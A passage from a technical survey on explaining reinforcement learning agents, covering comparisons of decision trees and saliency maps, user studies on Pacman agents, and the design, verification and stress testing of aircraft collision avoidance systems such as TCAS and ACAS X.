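| First altitude sensor | 0.6 | 1.0 |
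| Time | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The sensor ranks higher than time on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score, but time ranks higher on comprehensiveness because the agent loses nothing without the first sensor as long as the other one works. An engineer needs comprehensiveness to find out which single sensor the aircraft can do without, while sufficiency is more useful to a pilot who asks what was enough to favour a descent. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a general requirement for faithful explanations doesn't settle such choices, and that evaluators have to justify them by what the explanation is for.

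### A drone whose tree and saliency map only partly agree

Another check is to explain the same agent by two methods and compare the results. Brandenburger, Hoffmann and Charlish (2022), in *Co-Training an Observer and an Evading Target*, did this with a simulated drone that tracks a ground vehicle by radar. They trained the drone and the vehicle with PPO, rewarding the drone for locating the vehicle precisely and the vehicle for preventing this. The drone's network takes six inputs and returns a turn rate.

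They first computed the gradient of the drone's action at moments from a recorded episode. The gradients were largest for the time since the radar last saw the vehicle, the estimated distance to it and the uncertainty of its position. The vehicle's direction and the drone's own turn rate mattered less. They then recorded the network's actions on an even grid, with 21 values for each input, and fitted a tree. In the tree, direction and turn rate were much more important, and distance did not appear in the top levels.

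Brandenburger and colleagues expected this disagreement because the recorded moments come from states the drone often visits, while the grid gives equal weight to states it may rarely reach. They add that the tree is inexact because the grid is coarse and the tree's size is limited. The two methods also measure different things, since a gradient shows the effect of a tiny change in an input, whereas the top of a tree shows which inputs best divide the actions over the inputs' whole range. Computing gradients on the grid, or fitting a second tree to the recorded flights, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of states.

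The plotted trajectories showed that the vehicle followed the drone instead of fleeing, which neither method had revealed. According to Brandenburger and colleagues, staying close let the vehicle slip behind the drone, out of the radar's field of view, and forced the drone to turn sharply to find it again.

### Linear model trees and feature attributions for a docking ship

The drone study compares a tree with a saliency map, but a linear model tree can produce both kinds of explanation, because the weights in each leaf can serve as scores for the inputs. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) built one for a PPO network that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network has nine inputs and controls the force of three thrusters and the angle of two. Because these outputs are continuous, a tree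 almost never matches the network exactly, so fidelity is measured as an average error. Their tree had 681 leaves and an average error of about 8% to 9% of each output's range. It failed about 3% more often than the network.

In a follow-up, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) made the tree split on the ship's position first, then on obstacles and then on speed. A tree with 312 leaves built this way had errors of 1.3% to 2.2%, compared with 3.8% to 7.8% for a tree with 467 leaves and no fixed order. Building a tree with 50 leaves took 118 seconds instead of 171. From one starting point, where the route ran close to the edge of the harbour, the network docked but all three of their trees failed.

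The average error can also make a tree look worse than it is. A thruster's angle has no effect when the thruster produces no force, but a wrong angle still counts as an error. A tree that docks the ship by a different, workable route also gets a high error. Gjærum and colleagues therefore compared the paths, the total forces on the ship and the rewards as well.

These trees are far too large to read as a whole. Gjærum and colleagues instead ran the tree alongside the network and scored each input by its weight in the current leaf times its value. They argue that this has advantages over SHAP and LIME because both query the network on unrealistic inputs, and SHAP also takes too much computation for real-time use. These arguments are reasonable, but neither of the two papers reports running SHAP or LIME on the docking agent as a test. The nearest evidence is in *Explainable AI for path following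 with Model Trees*, a master's thesis on a different task, where the scores from model trees seemed comparable to SHAP's.

The leaf scores are also incomplete, because they ignore the tests that lead to the leaf. If a leaf's formula is a constant, no input gets any credit. This would happen for the value of descending in state A, even though the tree tested inputs to reach that leaf.

In the earlier study, Gjærum and colleagues also tried to confirm that the scores were correct. Once the ship had reached its berth, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle scored highest, and these were among the inputs that were changing most. They concluded that the explanation must be right because feed-forward networks are one-to-one, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. But a network that turns nine inputs into five outputs cannot be one-to-one, and it may ignore an input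 that varies a lot.

### Agreement and disagreement without a known answer

If two explanations answer the same question about the same states and contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The drone's gradients and tree did not answer the same question about the same states, so both could be accurate.

Disagreement between a tree and the network it explains can still help locate the network's failures. The docking tree differed most from the network in episodes where the network failed, and Gjærum and colleagues suggest using large differences to alert a human supervisor. The alert wouldn't show which of the possible causes they list was responsible: the tree may have had too little data in that situation, the network's behaviour may be too complicated for the tree, or the network may have no good strategy.

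Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that they are correct when the methods share a weakness. In state A, the gradient, relevance propagation, LEG with changes of 50 feet and the leaf of a linear model tree all give altitude a score of zero for the value of descending. They agree because all four describe the same region, where this value does not change with altitude, and none of them shows that altitude decided the direction of the manoeuvre.

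Explanation methods can be tested on cases built to have a known answer. Saulières mentions work by Amiri and colleagues, who generate data with known explanations and compare LIME's output with them. For the encounter, one could train a network to reproduce the four-test tree and check whether a saliency method identifies the right input in each state. But the network might compute the same actions differently from the tree, and a method that succeeds on a small rule chosen in advance may not succeed on a network that learned its own.

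When explanations of an existing agent disagree, an experiment in the simulator can settle the disagreement. For example, the drone's gradients indicated that distance was important, but its decision tree did not. Someone could move the vehicle farther away, keep its direction and the other inputs the same, and see whether the drone turns differently.

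## What people can do with the explanations

Researchers need to test explanations with people to find out whether they are useful, because a simulator can only show whether they are correct. Milani and colleagues reviewed 74 papers on explaining agents, and only 16 included a user study, according to Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). Those studies also evaluated explanations in many different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

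### The tasks and the ratings

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that researchers should measure what an explanation enables people to do. The most common task is to predict the agent's next action. A participant sees a state and an explanation, then picks an action from a list. The answer is easy to check but may be easy to guess. In the set of 100 aircraft encounters from the previous section, someone who always answered "hold" would be right 97 times without reading any explanation. The task is also not a fair test of explanations that name the next action, since they contain the answer.

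A variant is to work out what would have to change for the agent to act differently. In state A of the encounter, for example, the agent would hold instead of descending if the intruder were at least 450 feet above. A reader can find this number in the tree, but would have to guess it from a single clip.

In other studies, people choose the better of two agents, as they did with Amir and Amir's Pacman clips. This tests whether people would rely on the right agent, but they can choose correctly with only a vague idea of what either agent is doing.

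To test whether people can identify an agent's goal, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions. Participants see an explanation of one agent and pick its goal from a list. The researchers know the right answer because they wrote the reward function, although an agent that has learned its task badly may not behave in line with it.

In many studies, people also rate their trust, satisfaction or understanding, usually from 1 to 5. These ratings show what people like, which affects whether they will use a tool at all, but they don't show whether people would use it correctly. A pilot may find an explanation clear and satisfying and still expect a climb when the system is about to order a descent. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings can depend on how a question is worded and who answers it.

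### Working through a tree by hand

In studies of decision trees, participants usually get a policy and a state and work out the policy's output. In an early example, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people each traced five states through a tree, a list of rules and a simplified network, all of them policies for balancing a pole on a cart.

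*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes a study in which 34 participants worked with motorway driving policies. Each participant used a tree with formulas in its leaves, the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network. With each one, they calculated the acceleration and lane change for three sets of inputs. They got more answers right with the tree than with the network. They were faster with both the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The network is a weak comparison, however, because calculating a network's outputs by hand is rarely used as a way to explain it.

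*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two ways of writing a tree. A complete tree gives an action at every leaf. A contrastive tree describes only how the policy differs from one the reader already knows. Suppose a pilot knows the rule "descend if the intruder is level or above, otherwise climb". A contrastive tree for the encounter would have the pilot hold if τ ≤ 2, h ≥ 450 or h ≤ −450, and otherwise follow the known rule. It needs three tests instead of four, but the pilot has to remember the rule.

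Participants in the study memorised a simple policy for moving through a maze, then used decision trees to predict where another agent would go from a marked square, choosing from five possible answers. Small trees had 4 or 5 leaves, and large ones had 9 or 10.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster | Rated significantly easier |
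|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | neither | complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | complete | complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | neither | neither |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | complete | neither |

None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. The contrastive trees never did clearly better, even when they were half the size. People often explain things by contrast, but here the effort of recalling the known policy may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter tree.

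The policies in this study were randomly generated rules, not trained agents, so the results are about reading trees in general. Narayanan and colleagues also excluded 36 of the 87 recruits, who could not answer the practice questions correctly within two attempts. That may be the most important number in the study for anyone who hopes to give trees to the general public.

Even people who trace a tree correctly may not understand the agent. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, asked 50 people to work out the actions of a Pacman agent from a tree whose inputs are 16 unnamed features that a neural network extracts from the screen. One test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A person can follow such tests without learning anything about ghosts or pellets, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. The published questions also don't match the published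 tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree's first test is on feature 13.

In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) tested trees more realistically. They showed 231 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car and asked them to predict its next few actions, first without an explanation and then with one. Each person received a tree, a text, a simplified version of the text, or program code, all describing the same policy. According to their statistical model, people with the tree got 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with either text. But people with little experience of computer science gained relatively more from the simplified text than from the tree. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, so it is unclear which participants accounted for the tree's overall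 advantage.

### Clips with and without saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested policy summaries and saliency maps separately and together. They trained three Pacman agents. One was rewarded for the ordinary game score and another only for eating power pills, while the third also lost points whenever a ghost caught it. Each agent's summary had five clips, either picked at random or selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for important moments that differ from each other. Some participants also saw a saliency map, which was made by relevance propagation and shown as green highlighting on the video. The 133 participants were split into four groups of 33 or 34, one for each combination of clip selection method and the presence or absence of a saliency map.

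In one task, participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to the agent, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones. In the other, they chose from each pair of agents the one they wanted to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. This second task measures trust through people's choices instead of their self-reports.

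| Clips | Saliency map | Average score for objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column, so people who saw only random clips did little better than chance.

Huber and colleagues measured effect sizes with the rank-biserial correlation. This is the probability that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from another, minus the probability that they score lower. It is 0 if the groups do equally well and 1 if everyone in the first group outscores everyone in the second. For the objects task, the effect of selecting clips was 0.34 without saliency maps and 0.58 with them. For choosing the better agent, it was 0.30 without maps and 0.13 with them. All of these effects except the last were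 statistically significant.

The saliency maps had weaker effects. They seemed to help people choose the better agent when the clips were random (0.21, p = 0.062), and to improve written descriptions of strategy when the clips were selected (0.20, p = 0.088). Neither result was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The descriptions improved mainly because more people noticed that the agents responded to what was close to Pacman.

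In the objects task, adding saliency maps to random clips halved the average score. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped (p = 0.965). A one-sided test of whether they lowered scores would have given p of about 0.035. Nobody planned that test, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra explanation is harmless.

Many participants may have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave in the objects task mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer did when they compared agents. The 17 participants with more AI experience who completed the comparison did better with maps than without, but each group had only four or five of them.

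### Identifying an agent's goal

In an October 2025 study, Towers and colleagues compared more kinds of explanation. They trained four Pacman agents with DQN, each for a different goal: to eat dots, to eat power pills and the ghosts they make edible, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. The last goal makes no sense to a human player, so it tests whether people can recognise an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

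The 100 participants answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of what the agent had done in a similar state during training. The second was a chart and text showing the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next action. The fourth was a saliency map made with SARFA, which highlights the parts of the screen that affect that choice of action. Participants chose from the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

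| Explanation | Correct | People with at least 3 of 4 correct | Confident answers | Confident answers that were correct | Rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar state | 53.0% | 44 | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

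If everyone had guessed, about five people in 100 would have got at least three answers right, which is the number for saliency maps.

Only with the videos did people identify every goal clearly more often than chance. Their accuracy ranged from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that hunted ghosts. With the forecasts, accuracy reached 50.5% for the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards and people could recognize it by the minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%. With the next-action sentences, accuracy was highest for the survival goal, at 46.5%, but this was partly because people tended to choose survival whichever agent they saw.

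The saliency maps led people to particular wrong answers, and the most common answer was incorrect for all four goals. People most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that viewers assume the network gives weight to the same things they would when pursuing a goal. If that assumption is wrong, they will make the same mistake repeatedly, which is worse than being unsure.

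The study did not test decision trees. It used a single game, asked only four questions per method, and gave its lay participants only a short introduction to each method. Towers and colleagues report that some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing. They included comprehension questions but did not check later whether participants were still paying attention. Three of the four methods, all except SARFA, come from earlier work by Towers, so an independent replication would be useful, although one of the three, the next-action sentence, did poorly.

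### Feeling sure and being right

Participants were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers about the next-action sentences, but only 28% of those answers were correct. When they were very confident, they were right 21% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed. Confidence was a better indicator of accuracy for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones.

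People's overall ratings of each method were no better at predicting accuracy. They rated the next-action sentences almost as helpful as the videos for understanding the agent's goal, but the sentences led to about half as many correct answers. The reward forecasts came second in accuracy and last in every rating. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants said they understood a method and how accurate they were with it. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent. The forecasts require some knowledge of rewards, so people may have felt confused by them even when they could work out the answer.

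In the self-driving study, too, people's ratings did not match their results. They rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, even though they made better predictions with the tree. At the start, Tambwekar and Gombolay had shown some participants a video of the car crashing and others a video of it reaching the finish line, with the same policy driving in both. Those who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the system afterwards, but their prediction scores were not significantly different.

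Sometimes the two kinds of measure agree. In the objects task, Huber and colleagues found that selected clips improved both scores and satisfaction. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) explains teams of agents with diagrams showing the order of their tasks, and with written answers to questions such as when certain agents do a task. In two user studies, these explanations improved people's answers to questions about the agents, as well as their ratings of understanding and satisfaction. But a researcher who collects only ratings can't tell whether the two measures agree, as they did in these studies, or differ, as they did for the next-action sentences.

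### Does the ranking reflect the methods or the question?

People can identify an agent's goal more easily from explanations that show what happens later. Suppose a second agent in the aircraft encounter is rewarded for reaching a runway far below. In state A, both it and the original agent descend, so the sentence "the agent will descend" wouldn't help anyone tell them apart. A video could, because the original agent levels off 450 feet below the intruder and the other one keeps descending. If people had to predict the next action instead, the sentence would give them the answer, while the video might mislead them because similar states can lead to different actions.

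The low score of the next-action sentences is therefore due more to the question than to the method. It is harder to explain the saliency maps' poor results this way. Huber and colleagues cite two studies, by Iyer and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues, in which people used saliency maps to predict an agent's next action. That task is much closer to what the maps are meant to explain, but neither study found a clear advantage. In Huber and colleagues' own experiment, the maps added little to either task. The main exception is the experiment in which SARFA's maps helped chess players solve puzzles. Those players already knew the game and needed only a hint about which pieces mattered, while the Pacman participants had to work out what an unfamiliar agent was trying to do.

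The reward forecasts also showed the future, but they helped little with three of the four goals, so showing the future isn't enough to make an explanation work. The videos probably did better partly because people can recognise eating dots or chasing ghosts when they see it. Videos may have less of an advantage for an agent that controls a power grid, because most people would not recognise its behaviour on a screen.

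A readable tree might also do well at goal identification. In the runway example, only the original agent's tree would contain a test that makes the agent hold once the intruder is 450 feet above. But none of these studies gave people a tree, a saliency map and a clip of the same agent. In the tree studies, people mostly had to predict the policy's next action, which they could read directly from the tree. In several of the clip studies, they had to pick the better agent, which they could judge by watching. Trees and clips therefore scored high largely because the questions suited them, and the scores don't show which would help more with the same problem.

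## How aircraft collision avoidance systems decide, are verified and are regulated

Explanations of an aircraft collision avoidance system are for the engineers and officials who approve it, the pilots who have seconds to obey it, and the investigators who reconstruct incidents. The systems made for airliners did not learn by trial and error, but the newer one is based on the same equations as a DQN, and researchers have compressed tables like those it uses into neural networks. They have also checked the newer system by proof and by deliberately searching for failures, so one can compare what these methods and explanations offer.

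### TCAS and ACAS X

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It divides the distance to an intruder by the closing speed to estimate how much time is left, and compares the result with fixed thresholds. If it has to act, it picks the direction that would give more vertical separation, then the mildest advisory that gives enough separation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) notes that large transport and cargo aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system in the United States and many other countries. TCAS has been very successful at preventing collisions, but it would give more unnecessary alerts in denser traffic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore developed a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, accepted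 it as the next standard in September 2018.

TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X take the same inputs and give the same kinds of vertical advisory. The mildest are instructions not to climb, not to descend, or not to climb or descend faster than a stated rate. Stronger ones are instructions to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which is the 25 feet per second of the invented encounter. The system can increase this to 2,500 feet per minute, but only after first issuing the weaker instruction in the same direction. Advisories usually come 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Each aircraft also broadcasts the direction its system has selected, so that the other aircraft's system doesn't select the same one.

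### A table computed backwards from the collision

ACAS X replaces the hand-written rules with a large table of numbers. Its designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process with five state variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they meet horizontally, and the current advisory. Relative altitude and time are h and τ in the invented encounter. The state includes the current advisory because the penalty for the next one depends on it. For example, changing a climb to a descent carries a larger penalty than continuing the climb. The largest penalty by far is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

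The designers also wrote the model of how aircraft move, so they know the transition probabilities. A computer can then solve the Bellman equation directly, working backwards in time from the moment the aircraft meet. A DQN doesn't have these probabilities, so it has to estimate the same kind of values from experience.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a simplified encounter in which a near mid-air collision has a penalty of 1, each second of climbing or descending has a penalty of 0.01, and the intruder is either level with the ownship or above it. Each entry is the lowest penalty the ownship can still achieve.

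| Vertical gap | At the meeting | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before | 4 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 25 feet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50 feet | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 75 feet | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 feet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The costs at the meeting follow from the definition of a near mid-air collision. The computer fills in each earlier moment by trying every action and looking up the cost of the resulting state, one column to the left. One second before the meeting, a descent can still widen a gap of 75 feet to 100, but it can't widen a gap of 50 feet that far.

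With the intruder dead ahead and three seconds or less left, every action ends in a near mid-air collision, so the agent picks the one with the smallest penalty, which is to hold. The original agent also held in that state with two seconds left. Here, the agent holds because a gap of 75 feet counts as no better than a gap of zero. The real tables allow for random variation in how aircraft fly, which makes such cutoffs less sharp.

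In flight, ACAS X estimates the state, looks up the value of each advisory in a fixed table and issues the best one. Because its sensors are imprecise, it averages the values over the states the aircraft might be in. Anyone can look up how the advisories compared in a given state, which a PPO network doesn't allow, but the table entries don't form a rule that a person could read.

Lee and colleagues summarise simulations from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that compared the two systems:

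| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a near mid-air collision | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Encounters in which the aircraft cross in altitude | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 |
| Advisories reversed | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 |

On two other sets of encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% and 54%. All these probabilities are per simulated encounter, and the risk per flight is far lower because most flights never come so close to another aircraft.

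### Why researchers turned the tables into networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns, which requires different state variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. Each additional variable multiplies the number of entries in the table. With these seven, the table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics.

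In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to reproduce the table's values, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000. A small error in a value matters only if it changes which advisory ranks best. They therefore used a training objective that treats overestimates and underestimates differently, to preserve the ranking of the advisories. In simulation, the network performed very similarly to the table.

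Unlike VIPER, which turns a network into something easier to inspect, this compression replaces table entries that each have a meaning with network weights that have none. Like a distilled tree, the network is also only a copy, and it could differ dangerously from the table even if it performs well on average in simulation.

### What the proofs cover

Reluplex, the verification tool that Bastani and colleagues later timed against their Pong tree, was tested mainly on these networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 of them, one for each combination of previous advisory and time step. Each network has 300 ReLU units that can be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex starts by solving the linear part of the problem and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It then either proves that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output or returns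 an input that does.

One property concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and flying towards the ownship, with both aircraft very fast. The network must not output "clear of conflict", which means no advisory is needed. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks on which they tested it. Another property applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a gentle left turn. The network should then repeat that advisory or output "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which one network did neither. Reluplex ran out of time on a few other combinations of property and network.

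These results cover single outputs, but a series of individually defensible advisories can still lead to an unsafe encounter. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) analysed whole encounters in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They used tools such as Reluplex to bound the advice a network could give in each small region of states, then calculated every way the encounter could continue. They proved that networks modelled on ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft stayed within certain limits on their movement. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

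In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved at which positions and speeds each ACAS X advisory is safe, given assumptions about how the pilot responds. They found cases where a development version's advice conflicted with these conditions. Lee and colleagues object that exhaustive methods scale poorly, so people who use them often simplify the model or check only part of the system. A proof then holds for the simplified system, much as Farooq and Iqbal's results held for a model of their drones' trees.

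A proof covers infinitely many states, but only for the claim someone chose to check. In the original encounter, a solver would refute the claim that the agent never holds when the vertical gap is under 100 feet, with the state h = 0, τ = 2 as a counterexample. If the claim is limited to states with more than two seconds remaining, it is true in all of them, which no collection of clips could establish. But an engineer who had started with this narrower claim would get a valid proof and never learn what the agent does in the last two seconds. The four-test tree includes the rule "if τ ≤ 2, hold", so a reader can see this behavior without first thinking of a claim to check.

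A reader may still overlook a bad branch, so it is better to use explanations to find properties worth proving, and then use proofs to check whether they hold. A failed proof also returns a specific state that an engineer can run in the simulator to see what happens.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program that hid its internal state, which rules out most proofs and most saliency methods. Random testing is slow because, at 0.000174 near mid-air collisions per encounter, it takes about 17,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Their method, adaptive stress testing, instead uses a reinforcement learning agent to look for collisions.

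The agent does not fly either aircraft's avoidance system. It controls what the simulator would otherwise leave to chance, which in these experiments was how the pilots manoeuvred when they were not following an advisory. (During an advisory, it still controlled their turns and changes of speed.) Its reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near mid-air collision;
- −d if it doesn't, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest;
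- log p(x | s) for each step before the end, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of the chosen manoeuvre x in state s.

The agent can learn from the distance before it finds a collision, because the distance shows which of two harmless runs came closer to one. The logarithms lead it to favour likely collisions over unlikely ones. For example, one path to a collision might require three manoeuvres, each with a probability of 0.1, and another might require two with a probability of 0.5 and one with 0.01. The second path is more likely, at 0.0025 against 0.001, and it earns more because its logarithms add up to −6.0 rather than −6.9. The bonus has to be large enough that any collision earns more than any near miss.

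The agent could not observe the program's state, so Lee and colleagues let the agent choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the sequence can stand in for the state. Monte Carlo tree search then tries many sequences and spends more simulations on those that have earned more reward.

Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions and found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. The starting positions were likely to lead to conflict and the search then tried to cause a collision, so these figures are not failure rates. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that an encounter is safe. Comparing the search with random simulation is more informative. In the two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no near mid-air collisions within the same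 computing time.

Several failures arose from the pilots' delay in responding, which the simulator set at five seconds for a first advisory and three seconds for later ones. In one encounter, two aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisories appeared but before the pilots responded. One then began its climb from below the other. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but because of the delay the reversal came too late, and the aircraft had a near mid-air collision 36 seconds into the encounter.

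Other failures happened only when a pilot first did the opposite of the advisory, or suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues think sudden manoeuvres are even rarer in practice than in their model, because the model leaves out the warnings about nearby traffic that pilots receive before any advisory. Making ACAS X react earlier would help in such cases but would cause more alerts in all others. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by sensor noise.

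In encounters between three aircraft, the search found a weakness in the coordination messages, which pass between two aircraft at a time. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages, got the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

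### Failures of one system that the other avoids

A variant of the method runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. It rewards the agent when the ACAS X encounter ends in a near mid-air collision and the TCAS encounter does not. In effect, it searches for the kind of clip described earlier, on which two agents disagree, but counts only disagreements that determine whether a near mid-air collision occurs.

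Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting encounters, or 27,000 in all. Only 28 contained a near mid-air collision that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. With the roles reversed, they found 39 paths with a near mid-air collision that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The 28 paths came from 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22. Paths with the same start may be variations on one failure, so the gap between the systems may be wider than the path counts suggest.

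In one of the 28 encounters, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they were moving too fast to do so before their altitudes crossed. It then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which brought them back together. TCAS issued no advisory in the same encounter, and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ACAS X's late alerts, which are also the reason it disturbs pilots less often.

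In one TCAS failure, two aircraft approached nearly head-on at the same altitude. The advisories appeared just as the aircraft crossed, so obeying them reduced the separation. TCAS reversed its advisories, the pilots responded late again, and the aircraft crossed a second and a third time before the near mid-air collision. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and did not change its first advisory, probably because it tracks altitude better. Both systems have to estimate the intruder's vertical speed from altitudes reported in steps of 25 feet.

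### Decision trees that describe the failures

Lee and colleagues sorted these failures by hand, which becomes impractical as the number of failures grows. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) automates the sorting with decision trees. A test such as "h ≤ 100" suits a single state but not a recording, where the same event can happen at any second. The paper's trees therefore branch on logical expressions built from a grammar. With a grammar based on temporal logic, these expressions can refer to the order and duration of events. For example, a test might check whether the aircraft cross in altitude between an advisory and the pilot's response.

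The method groups similar recordings and describes each group by the expressions that distinguish it from the others. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to near mid-air collisions from simulations used in developing ACAS X.

Such a tree explains failures by assigning recorded collisions to groups. It doesn't predict which advisory ACAS X will issue, so fidelity in the usual sense does not apply to it. It also covers only the collisions already found, which depend on the simulator's model of pilots. An engineer may still find it more useful than a tree that reproduced the whole policy table, which would probably be too large to read. A description such as "the aircraft crossed before the pilot responded" points to something the designers could change.

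### What European guidance asks of an explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules for AI in aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems can decide or act automatically while a person oversees them. Level 3 systems, which the agency calls advanced automation, run with little or no human intervention in real time.

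EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 is a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers explanations for developers and for analysis after operations under AI assurance, and explanations for operational users under human factors. Developers are to identify who besides the user needs an explanation, what each person needs to know, and which methods will provide it. The system has to record the data investigators need to reconstruct its behaviour. Pilots and controllers should get valid, clear and suitably detailed explanations in time for them to be useful.

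The methods compared so far suit some of these readers better than others. A distilled tree could help a developer, and an investigator could replay the recorded trajectory and apply a saliency method to the moment of the decision. A pilot hardly has time to study a highlighted display if an advisory comes 20 seconds before a possible collision and the pilot is expected to start responding within five seconds. ACAS X gives the instruction without the reasons, so the pilot has to rely on training and earlier traffic alerts to understand it.

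The guidance lets the applicant choose the method. In the conference paper, EASA says only that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". It suggests that authorities ask how the designers handled alerts, explanations, overrides and training, and warns that having a person "in the loop" is not enough.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly criticizes the guidance on the operational design domain, the range of conditions an AI component must handle. The agency sets objectives for this domain, but no regulatory guidance names the tools and methods for meeting them. This also affects explanations, because the operational design domain is the natural source of test states for measuring a copy's fidelity.

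### The proposed rules and reinforcement learning

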